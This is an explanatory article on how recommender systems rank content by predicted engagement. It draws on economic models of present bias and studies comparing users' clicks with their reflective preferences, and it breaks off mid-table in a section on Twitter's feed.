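# Whose interests recommender systems should serve: the momentary user, the long-term self, or a future self

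## What recommender systems optimise, and three versions of the user

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular user. Recommender systems fill the YouTube home page, the Facebook feed and the "For You" timeline on X, and they suggest songs on Spotify and possible partners on Tinder. They exist because these services hold far more material than anyone could look through. Most work by predicting whether a user will tap, keep watching, comment or scroll past in the next few seconds or minutes.

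What a person does in the moment may differ from what they would choose after thinking about it. Both may differ from what they will want a year later, by which time the recommendations may have changed their tastes. A designer who wants to serve "the user" therefore has to choose which version of the user to serve. Designers often make this choice without noticing, when they decide what the system predicts and how much each prediction counts.

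### From the whole catalogue to one screen

Ruth, an invented user, opens a video app in bed at 11 pm. Clips of celebrity gossip draw her in easily. She owns a guitar she has been meaning to learn, and she would like to get more sleep.

The app has to choose a handful of videos from its whole catalogue for her first screen. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the usual design from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They describe four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking.

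At the moderation stage, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as copyright infringements, hate speech or health misinformation. Some doubtful items stay in the pool with a flag that lowers their ranking later. The filters typically run once for everybody, so Ruth and her neighbour lose the same videos. The later stages run separately for each user.

Candidate generation cuts the remaining catalogue down to few enough items for a slower, more accurate model to score. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual figure at about 500. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes YouTube's candidate generator as reducing billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Bekavac and Mayer's *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that X gathers about 1,700 posts each time a user opens the timeline, both from accounts the user follows and from strangers. Where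 a platform recommends strangers' items, the generator is often a smaller, cruder version of the ranking model. If it leaves out a good guitar lesson, the ranking model never scores that lesson.

Ranking then gives each surviving candidate a number, the ranking score, and sorts the candidates from highest to lowest.

That score ignores the other videos in the list, so Ruth's top ten could all concern the same celebrity divorce. Re-ranking adjusts the order by considering the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same account, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of similar videos within a given stretch. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), platforms have a commercial reason for such adjustments, because a monotonous feed may hold attention better in the short term but make the platform less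 pleasant to use over time. Ruth sees the re-ranked list with advertisements added from a separate system.

### The ranking score

The ranking score matters most in this process, and it is based mostly on engagement. Engagement is observable behaviour on a platform, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares, watch time and session length. Users do some of these things deliberately, like pressing a heart, and hardly notice others, such as how long a post stays on the screen ("dwell time").

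For each candidate, a machine-learning model trained on past engagement estimates the probability that this user will respond in each of several ways. The system multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here S is the ranking score, p₁ is the predicted probability of one behaviour, such as a like, if the item appears on the user's screen, and w₁ is the weight, or number of points, that the platform gives that behaviour. A weight can be negative, as for a tap on "see fewer posts like this". The score depends on predictions about one viewer, so a thousand likes from other people raise a clip's score for Ruth only to the extent that they change the model's estimate of what Ruth will do.

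In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that its weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The code X released in 2025 predicts 15 kinds of engagement, but Bekavac and Mayer found that every weight in it was a placeholder of zero and the real values were kept elsewhere, so outsiders couldn't see which kinds X rewarded. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply to 5.0.

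Suppose a forty-second gossip clip and a twelve-minute guitar lesson for beginners have reached the ranking stage for Ruth. The weights and probabilities below are made up.

| Predicted behaviour | Weight | Gossip clip: probability | Gossip clip: points | Guitar lesson: probability | Guitar lesson: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Likes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
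| Comments | 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Saves for later | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| **Ranking score** | | | **1.47** | | **0.64** |

The gossip clip scores more than twice as high as the lesson, and every forecast in the table could be accurate. Its lead comes from the top row, because a tired person can easily finish forty seconds of gossip but probably won't finish a twelve-minute lesson on chord shapes. The lesson does much better only on being saved for later, which adds few points.

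If the platform raises the weight on saving from 2 to 10 and changes nothing else, the lesson scores 1.84 and the clip 1.55, so the lesson goes first. Weighting a save ten times as heavily as a like is plausible, since X currently does the same for replies. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how a user will react, which is a forecasting task, and deciding how much each reaction should count, which is a judgement the platform makes. More data and better models improve the forecasts, but the platform still has to decide whether a save should count for 2 or for 10.

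Thorburn and colleagues list several ways platforms set their weights. Some favour one behaviour, as YouTube does with watch time. Facebook has varied the weights from user to user. Instagram has adjusted them when the interface changes, because a bigger like button attracts more casual likes, which makes each like less informative. Google and LinkedIn have used software to search for the weights that do best on an overall target such as retention (whether users come back days, weeks or months later).

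Real formulas also include signals other than engagement. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified one in which a share adds 10 points and a comment 3, while the estimated probability that an item is clickbait subtracts 10 and that it is low-quality news subtracts 7. In Lawfare, a group that included Instagram policy staff objected to the claim that platforms optimise only for engagement, and pointed to other signals such as freshness, relevance and answers to user surveys. The objection is partly fair. No large platform is known to use predicted engagement alone, but "optimising for engagement" means that it makes up most of the score.

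Re-ranking softens the result a little further. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of X's August 2026 code, an author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%. If Ruth's app used those rates, and one creator had made four gossip clips worth 1.47 each, the guitar lesson would still rank below the first two clips, but it would tie with the third and rank above the fourth.

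### Behaviour as a stand-in for preference

A designer who ranks by engagement may still care what Ruth wants, and usually assumes that her behaviour shows it. Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford illustrates the difference with music, contrasting the tastes a person professes with their listening record.

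Revealed preference appeals to designers partly because economics has long trusted it more than stated preference. What people say can fail to predict what they do, as when they say they would pay extra for healthy food and then order the cheap burger. They may also give the answer they think the questioner wants to hear. Behavioural data is also more plentiful. Ruth produces it every second she has the app open, but she only occasionally answers a survey or touches a "show less" button. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, note that this scarcity makes stated preferences harder to predict and to optimise. Platforms do collect stated preferences and use some in ranking, but only in a minor role.

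Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, spell out the usually implicit argument that users want to spend the time they spend watching videos, and that what they want is best for them, so a platform that maximises watch time benefits them. A person could accept that users' behaviour shows what they want without accepting that what they want is best for them, or vice versa. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, describe a similar account as dominant in research on recommender systems, though they think it defective.

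Asking Ruth what she wants may not produce a considered answer. If the question "Do you want more like this?" pops up between two clips, she may tap "yes" as thoughtlessly as she tapped the clip. A person's reflective preference is what they want after thinking about it, including which wants they would like to have. Some surveys try to capture it by asking for an "ideal preference".

Brown analyses recommender systems using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A first-order desire is for a thing, such as Ruth's desire to see the next clip. Her second-order desire is to want the clips less and to feel like picking up the guitar instead. Brown's own example is a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every morning, but she does not endorse that desire and would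 rather be a painter. Brown adds that such preferences do not always exist before someone looks for them. The lawyer might realise what she wants only when a colleague asks whether she always pictured herself in this job, and the question would then have helped to form her preference.

The kinds of preference often match. If Ruth watches a favourite comedian, says she likes the show and is glad afterwards that she watched, a system that goes by her behaviour will serve her well. They conflict when she chooses between gossip and guitar videos. Her viewing history is full of gossip, and she might give either answer in an ordinary survey, depending on when and how she was asked. On reflection, she would choose a short guitar lesson and then sleep.

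### Ruth now, Ruth on reflection, Ruth in a year

The momentary user is the person choosing right now, with their current impulses. For Ruth, that is the woman in bed at 11 pm, and the probabilities in the table are forecasts of what she will do then. On a Saturday morning with the guitar on her lap, her chance of finishing the lesson might be 0.6 instead of 0.1, even though her goals would be the same. That would raise the lesson's score to 1.64 and put it ahead of the gossip clip under the original weights.

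The long-term self is the same person judging on reflection, with present goals for their life as a whole. "Long-term" describes how far ahead the person's concerns reach, not when this self exists. Tonight, Ruth feels the impulse to watch one more clip, but her long-term self already wants to be asleep by midnight and to play the guitar one day.

The future self is the person at a later date, whose tastes and values may have changed, partly because of what the system recommended. In a year, Ruth may care only for clips and have sold her guitar without missing it, or she may play with friends most weeks and find celebrity gossip dull. The feed may have some influence on which of these happens. The Ruth who wakes up tired tomorrow is also a later person, but she still has tonight's tastes, and tonight's long-term self would already make the same complaint. The future self becomes a separate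 party only once her tastes or values have changed.

Two problems are easily confused here. One is a conflict within a person now, between the momentary user and the long-term self. This conflict can exist without any change in the person's tastes. Ruth could watch clips every night for ten years, regret it every morning, and have the same unfulfilled wish to learn the guitar throughout. Researchers often model the conflict as one between a fast, impulsive decision-maker and a slow, forward-looking one within the same person, called system 1 and system 2. Philosophers disagree about whether the reflective side should have the final say.

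The other problem is that the person can change over time, even without any inner conflict. Ruth might enjoy the clips wholeheartedly and have no plans for her evenings, yet a year of watching them could still change her interests and her standards for a good evening. Any such change in a user's tastes is a preference shift, whether or not the recommender caused it. For example, Ruth might become a musician because a new neighbour has a band.

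When Ruth is in conflict with herself tonight, both sides of the conflict are present, and a designer could at least ask her about it when she is calmer. But the designer can't yet ask the person she will be in a year. That person's answer may also depend on what the app has shown her in the meantime, in which case the system would have influenced how she judges it.

Change can also make a conflict disappear. If Ruth ends up caring only for clips, her reflective preference will have shifted to match her existing behaviour, and she would report no regret in a survey. If she becomes someone who plays music, some conflict will remain, because gossip will still tempt her on nights when she is tired.

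## How a feed can hold attention while giving less value

Ruth means to watch one clip and then sleep, but at midnight she is still watching. Economists were studying broken plans like hers long before video feeds existed. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a person who makes the best possible plan for the future and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz found that the person will generally abandon the plan, even if everything turns out as expected.

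The problem comes from how people value future pleasures. Strotz gave the example of champagne on 26 September. Someone may look forward to it because that day is their birthday, which stays true as the date approaches. They may also care about it less because it is months away, but the wait gets shorter every day. Strotz proved that people will stick to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, such as 1% for every week of delay. Otherwise, the relative importance of two future dates changes as they approach, and people may reverse their choice between them.

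### Present bias

Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), drew on experiments with animals and people in which a short delay mattered a great deal and further delay mattered much less. To capture this, he borrowed a formula that Phelps and Pollak had devised in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the enjoyment a person gets now, u₁ the enjoyment one period from now, and so on. δ (delta) measures ordinary patience and multiplies enjoyment once for each period of delay. β (beta), between 0 and 1, multiplies all future enjoyment once, and a β below 1 represents present bias. In one of Laibson's illustrations, β is 0.6 and δ is 0.99, so successive periods have weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The first period of delay takes away about 40% of the value, and each later one takes away 1% of what remains.

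Suppose Ruth is choosing between a documentary and a comedy. The documentary gives her 2 units of enjoyment while she watches and 7 later, because she keeps thinking about it. The comedy gives her 6 while she watches and none afterwards. Let δ be 1, to keep the sums simple, and β be 0.5.

If she is choosing for next week, all of the enjoyment is in the future, so β halves it. The documentary comes to 0.5 × (2 + 7) = 4.5 and the comedy to 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she puts the documentary on her list. When the evening arrives, the documentary is worth 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5 and the comedy 6, so she watches the comedy. Neither film has changed, and she has learned nothing new about them. She switches because β no longer halves the enjoyment she gets that evening, which is all of the comedy's 6 but only 2 of the documentary's 9.

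Impatience alone would not produce this reversal. If Ruth had no present bias but halved the value of everything with each period of delay, she would prefer the comedy both for tonight, by 6 to 5.5, and for next week, by 3 to 2.75. She might be short-sighted, but she would watch what she had planned to watch.

Laibson models such a person as a series of selves, one for each period, each in control only during its own period. How well the selves' choices fit together depends on foresight. Strotz called people who don't foresee that they will break their plans "spendthrift". People who do foresee it can restrict their later choices in advance or make only plans they will carry out. Economists now call the first group naive and the second sophisticated.

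### Two decision-makers and a stream of videos

Choosing a film takes a decision, but in a feed Ruth may go from one clip to the next without consciously deciding to. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to eating potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl without quite meaning to, and a considerate host refills it. The host has mistaken what the guest did for what the guest wanted, though the same inference would probably have been right for a bowl of salad.

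The platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is like this host. They set aside advertising and profit and suppose the company wants only to make its users happy. Its one limitation is that it can see how long people stay but not how much value they get.

The model splits the user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. These names come from psychology, but the model draws more on economists' work on present bias and divided selves than on any theory of two kinds of thinking.

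System 2 decides whether to open the app in the first place. After each video, system 1 reacts first. If the video appealed to it, Ruth goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, system 2 gets its turn, and she leaves if she has had what she came for. Four numbers describe how this goes:

- p is the probability that a video appeals to system 1 and so pulls Ruth on to another. Kleinberg and colleagues call it "moreishness".
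- q is the probability, after each video, that system 2 is still interested. They call it "span", because a higher q means that the interest lasts longer.
- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while the interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever Ruth would otherwise do with the time, such as sleeping.

A session has two phases. The first is the wanted phase, in which system 2 is still interested. It lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, or ten if q is 0.9, and each video leaves Ruth better off by v − W. System 1 may also be urging her to stay, but this makes no difference yet, because system 2 would keep her watching anyway.

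The overrun begins when system 2 has had enough. The videos are now worth nothing to it, and each still costs W in lost sleep. Ruth gets away as soon as a video fails to appeal to system 1. If the last video she wanted already fails to do so, she leaves at once and there is no overrun at all. On average the overrun lasts for p/(1 − p) videos. Adding up both phases gives:

Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

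Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value here means how much better off Ruth is, in system 2's judgement, than if she had never opened the app. If the formula gives a negative number, system 2 predicts this and she doesn't open the app, so value and length are both zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, and the platform gradually shifts towards videos that are more gripping but otherwise no better or worse, so that only p changes.

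| p | Wanted videos | Overrun videos | Session length | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the average session more than a third longer and cuts its value by five sixths. Companies usually evaluate such changes with an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users. If this company judged the test by session length, it would conclude that its users liked the new version better.

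At 10/11, Ruth watches twenty videos and gets no more value than she would from going to bed. If the feed becomes any more gripping, she quits. The company sees only growth until that point, then loses a user with very long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to going "cold turkey", and observe that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. The result doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. They prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

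### Why longer sessions are hard to interpret

Now suppose that nothing in the feed appeals to system 1, so p is 0, and the platform finds videos that hold Ruth's real interest longer. If q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, her average session grows from ten videos to twenty and its value from 10 to 20. The company sees the same twenty-video average as in the table, where the session was worth nothing.

A full record of session lengths wouldn't necessarily settle the matter either, because swapping p and q leaves their distribution unchanged. A hobby feed might have a q of 0.9, a p of 0.5 and a v of 2, while a gossip feed has a q of 0.5, a p of 0.9 and a v of 6. Sessions on both average eleven videos. Ruth gets a value of 9 from the hobby feed, where she wanted ten of the eleven. She gets 1 from the gossip feed, where she wanted two very good videos and then sat through nine more.

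Gripping videos can also be valuable. A witty guitar teacher may appeal to system 1 and also teach better than a dull one. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse this case by letting v rise along with p. If v is 2 + p and the other numbers stay as before, Ruth does best when p is about 0.68. Her sessions then average twelve videos and are worth 14.7, against 10 when p is 0. Session length, however, keeps growing until p reaches about 0.95, at which point she watches almost thirty videos and gets nothing out of the session. A company that pursues longer sessions therefore helps her until p reaches 0.68 and harms her after that, but it can't tell the difference from session length, which rises in both cases.

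The gap can also arise without impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the content that keeps people longest differs from the content that serves them best, the longer-holding content must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value per item. A padded guitar course would fit the latter description. If p is 0 throughout, nothing tempts Ruth to stay against her better judgement. A compact course with a v of 2 and a q of 0.9 keeps her for ten videos and is worth 10. A course that takes longer to teach the same chords, with a v of 1.4 and a q of 0.95, keeps her for twenty and is worth 8.

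Ranking by engagement works well when no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. The content that produces the longest sessions is then close to the best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on how much value the user can lose when the platform chooses the feed with the longest sessions. If moreishness (p) never exceeds 0.1, value per item (v) is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible feed would give ten-video sessions, the user loses at most about 1.2 units of value out of roughly 10. They suggest calculus tutorials as an everyday case where behaviour tracks value, since the tutorial with the most views may be the best. They contrast this with clickbait, which can get many views and have little value.

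Mixing different kinds of content shortens overruns more than one might expect. If a feed draws at random from several sources, its p is the average of theirs. Suppose half of Ruth's videos come from a source with a p of 0.9 and half from one with a p of 0.1, and both hold her interest equally well. The feed's p is then 0.5, and her average overrun is one video. It would be nine if every video came from the more gripping source, because the plainer videos give system 2 more chances to leave.

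Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company trying to interpret longer sessions count how many people come, as well as how long they stay. With a v of 2 and a q of 0.9, a session provides 20 units of value in total, however long the overrun, while the person gives up an alternative worth W for every video. A person therefore opens the app only if W is below 20 divided by the session length. At a p of 0.5, a session lasts eleven videos, so everyone whose alternative is worth less than 1.82 per video opens the app. At a p of 0.9, a session lasts nineteen videos, and only those whose alternative is worth less than 1.05 open it. Raising p lengthens sessions but drives away people with better alternatives. A company that looks only at average session length among active users will miss their departure.

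Survey answers can also help, even if there are far too few to rank videos by. If reported satisfaction rises with session length up to a point and then falls, the content is probably both highly valuable and hard to stop watching. The effects of adding autoplay or break reminders are another clue, since both change how often system 2 decides whether to keep watching.

### How impulse gets into the data

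When p is 0.9, nine of the nineteen videos in Ruth's average session play after system 2 wanted to leave. When p is 0.5, only one in eleven does. The platform's logs record these extra videos in the same way as the ten she wanted, and a ranking model trained on those logs learns from both. So as a feed becomes more gripping, a larger share of the platform's data about Ruth comes from videos she would rather have skipped.

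Lerman (2026) makes a similar but more general argument in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person, so a system rewarded for accurate prediction will tend to specialise in them. The argument is plausible, but it rests on general psychological findings about quick reactions, and Lerman doesn't measure how much of any platform's data comes from impulsive behaviour.

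Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested a related prediction, using prejudice as their example of a reaction that people may not endorse on reflection. In a laboratory task, participants picked films recommended by strangers whose names suggested whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, and did so more strongly when randomly assigned to choose in a hurry. The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked the other group's recommendations lower than the second did.

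Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook's News Feed, which people scroll through quickly, and "People You May Know", where they think a little harder about whom to accept as a friend. The researchers asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts and compared the answers with Facebook's rankings. Among posts that users wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. The difference was large enough that own-group posts from the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other-group posts from the next quarter up. The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India. They did not detect such a bias in "People You May Know" in either country.

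The laboratory result is the stronger evidence, because only the time pressure differed between the two groups. The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond to them, and outsiders can't see how either works. Users may also have hidden their prejudices in the survey, but that would probably have produced a similar discrepancy in the friend suggestions. Neither study measured regret over wasted evenings. They support the narrower claim that a system trained on hasty behaviour can depart further from what people say they want than one trained on slower behaviour.

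More data of the same kind won't remove the problem. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) compares a platform to a submarine commander using sonar. The commander needs the physics of sound in water to learn anything about the surroundings from the time an echo takes to return. Likewise, a platform can infer preferences from clicks only with a theory of how preferences, habits and impulses produce them. More clicks will improve the forecast of the next click, but they don't provide that theory.

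A recommender that ignored every quick reaction would lose useful information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out that automatic responses are usually useful, and sometimes better than deliberate ones, when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting. Someone who has played the guitar for twenty years may know within three seconds that a lesson is too easy, and a recommender should learn from that skip.

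### Separating enrichment from temptation

The model of wanted and unwanted videos suits a feed that plays one item after another. On a page of thumbnails, Ruth has to pick something, and each extra thumbnail is another chance to tempt her system 1. If each of ten thumbnails has a 10% chance of tempting her, the chance that at least one does is about 65%.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, take up the question of what people pick from such a menu, and go on to design a recommender for it. They give every item two scores for each user. Enrichment is the value that the user gets from consuming it. Temptation is its immediate appeal, apart from that value. When people choose, they go by a weighted mixture of the two:

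Choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

When they rate an item afterwards, they use the same two ingredients, but with weight f in place of c. Anwar and colleagues assume that f is larger than c for everybody, because rating something usually takes more thought than picking something to watch.

Enrichment and temptation can be separated because they affect choices and ratings differently. Suppose Ruth's c is 0.25 and her f is 0.75. A gossip clip with a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 5 must then have an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8, while a guitar lesson with a choice score of 4 and a rating score of 6 must have an enrichment of 7 and a temptation of 3. A system that used only her choices would rank the clip far ahead of the lesson. If it used only her ratings, it would rank the lesson first but underestimate how much more enriching it is, because temptation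 affects ratings too.

In practice the weights are unknown too. Anwar and colleagues estimate them together with the other unknowns, using records of what the platform showed, what each user chose and how they rated it. The platform must be able to tell when someone turned down all its suggestions and did something else, but need not know what that was. It also needs to know roughly how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which Anwar and colleagues propose to learn through brief user surveys.

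A worthwhile recommendation achieves nothing if the user ignores it, so it matters what else the user could choose. One of the three researchers once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched it on a fifteen-hour flight, with little else to do.

So the recommender picks the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user will do something else instead:

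Expected enrichment = P × enrichment of the item + (1 − P) × average enrichment of the alternatives

P is the probability that the user chooses the item. Suppose the feed could offer Ruth the gossip clip, the full guitar lesson or a lively three-minute song tutorial. The probabilities below are invented. If she declines, she will either open another app, which has an enrichment of 2, or go to sleep, which has an enrichment of 9.

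| Recommended video | Enrichment | P | Expected enrichment if the alternative is another app | Expected enrichment if the alternative is sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 4 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Full guitar lesson | 7 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Song tutorial | 6 | 0.7 | 4.8 | 6.9 |

If Ruth would otherwise open another app, the tutorial is the best choice because it is appealing enough to keep her and still fairly enriching. If she would otherwise sleep, the full lesson is the best item to show her because she will probably decline it, though showing her nothing would be even better.

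Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing this way each time also gives the best total over many rounds, provided the platform knows all the scores and is uncertain only about which alternative the user has at that moment. They also show that an additional recommendation can do harm in their model, because a very tempting but worthless item can draw users away from everything better on the page. In conventional theory, an additional recommendation can't do harm because users can ignore it.

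To test the method, they simulated 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside activities. The simulated users weighted temptation heavily when choosing and enrichment heavily when rating. After 25 rounds of random suggestions, they ran the new recommender and four others for 50 rounds each. The others ranked items by enrichment alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks. The new method gave users the most enrichment in every setting, even when it had to estimate the scores from past data.

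Among the other methods, ranking by clicks or temptation did better than ranking by ratings or enrichment when the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the activities outside. The engaging items were mediocre, but they kept people from less enriching activities. When the outside activities were more enriching, ranking by clicks or ratings did harm by drawing people away from them.

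Anwar and colleagues also tested their method on MovieLens, a set of 32 million film ratings by about 201,000 people. The data include no recommendations or clicks, so the researchers invented both, using the dates of the ratings to reconstruct the order in which people might have watched the films. They assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, estimated how tempting each film was, and treated those estimates as the truth for another 50 simulated rounds. Their method again did better than ranking by ratings or clicks.

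This is weaker evidence than the phrase "real-world data" suggests. The ratings are real, but the choices were generated from the same theory that the recommender relies on. The method should help people if they choose and rate as Anwar and colleagues suppose, but nobody has yet shown that they do. A person who taps five stars out of habit, for example, is not weighing enrichment more heavily than when she chose the film. The approach also suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Instagram, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, because people see most items on a social feed whether they choose them or not.

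### What the models leave out

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each video as an independent draw from a pool that stays the same throughout the session. Real platforms put the highest-scoring items first and adapt to what people watch, so finishing one gossip clip may bring up three more. The pull could then grow just as Ruth's interest is running out, and she would keep watching past that point for longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes that system 2's interest ends abruptly, but people in the model behave in much the same way if the value of each video fades gradually.

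Tastes are fixed in both models. Ruth's thousandth gossip clip affects her the same way as her first, and she forms no habit after a year of clips. Kleinberg and colleagues say, however, that habit may be a major cause of overuse. Their quantity p describes the pull of the next item, not addiction, in which past consumption changes how a person feels both with and without the product.

They also assume a sophisticated user, and the reassuring part of the result depends on that assumption. Ruth doesn't need to know p or q, but she has to judge correctly what an average session is worth to her. That is why the value in the table never falls below zero. Suppose p is really 0.95 and she believes it is 0.8. She opens the app expecting a session worth 6, watches 29 videos on average, and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had gone to sleep. If she blames a bad day and makes the same mistake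 tomorrow, she will keep coming back, and the company won't be able to detect the problem from its number of active users.

Kleinberg and colleagues' most consequential assumption, which they state openly, is that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. They therefore give no weight to any pleasure that system 1 gets from the overrun. If they counted that pleasure, and each of Ruth's nine overrun videos gave her 0.6 of it, her session at a p of 0.9 would be worth 6.4 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth more than 1, she would gain from every additional video. Anwar and colleagues leave open what enrichment consists of, but they too exclude temptation from what they maximise, and describe this as a choice of which self to serve. Strotz doubted that an appeal to what the consumer wants could settle such a choice, because a person over time is "an infinity of individuals" who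 want different things.

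## Experiments comparing what people choose with what they say they want

Ruth's switch from the documentary to the comedy resembles the choices people made in an experiment reported in *Mixing Virtue and Vice* (1999). Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman let people pick from a list that ran from light comedies to demanding films such as *Schindler's List*. About two thirds of the picks for the same evening were lowbrow, compared with fewer than 40% of the picks for a week later. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (2009), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman found a similar pattern among customers of an online DVD rental service, who kept documentaries longer than action films before returning them. The gap narrowed as customers gained experience with the service.

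An unwatched DVD is ambiguous evidence of what a customer wants, because they may be waiting for a free evening to watch a long, serious film. Later researchers asked people directly what they wanted and compared their answers with what they chose.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built two recommenders that differed only in whether they predicted what people actually wanted to read or what they would ideally want to read. The researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts about news articles. Participants rated how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later, how much they "actually" wanted to read it, and how much they would "ideally" want to. The researchers picked ten articles for which the actual and ideal ratings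 differed a lot, then trained models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of those ten from the person's reactions to the other 42.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles and then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Each participant was randomly assigned to receive the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or an article picked at random. For many people the actual and ideal recommendations were the same article, so the main comparison covers only the 2,504 people in those two groups for whom they differed. The actual-preference recommender was more likely to pick a report on a salacious paternity scandal, and the ideal-preference recommender was more likely to pick personal finance tips.

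Participants first judged the recommendation before reading the article. They then chose between reading the recommended article and reading a random one from the ten. Whatever they chose, everyone then had to read and rate the recommended article. The results are averages on a seven-point scale, except for the choice and the price.

| Question | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
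|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Time well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| The company has my best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People chose the article matched to their ideal preferences less often than the one matched to their actual preferences, and enjoyed it less, but they thought it had done them more good. It also left them slightly more inclined to use the service again, which matters to a company. Khambatta and colleagues had registered eleven predictions in advance, and ten came true. The other was that the actual-preference articles would leave people keener to read similar ones. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the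 random one on every measure.

One article in one sitting can't show what a month of such recommendations would do. It is also much easier for people to say they would use a service again than to come back to it. The differences in the table are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary feed, because the researchers chose the ten articles for their large gaps. On a real feed, the 60% who turned down the ideal article would have got no benefit from it. However, the researchers found that the ideal article's advantages held both for people who had chosen their article and for people who had not.

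The comparison is also only partly one between behaviour and words, because no model here learned from clicks. "Actual" preference was a survey answer too, though evidently one that tracked what people would choose. The models also differed in how well they picked articles for their targets. In the training data, the article picked for ideal preference scored about 15 points out of 100 higher than the other on the ideal ratings, while the article picked for actual preference scored only about 4 points higher on the actual ratings. A commercial system trained on billions of clicks would find more tempting articles, and might widen the gap in clicks and enjoyment as well as the gap in regret.

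### What readers wanted from Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users the tweets they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the ten tweets ranked highest for each person and covered the screen so that the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. This chronological feed served as the baseline because it reflects people's own decisions about whom to follow. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

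| Answer | Engagement feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted, all tweets | 64.8% | 62.6% |
| Not wanted, all tweets | 13.3% | 13.4% |
| Wanted, political tweets | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| Not wanted, political tweets | 22.0% | 16.2% |

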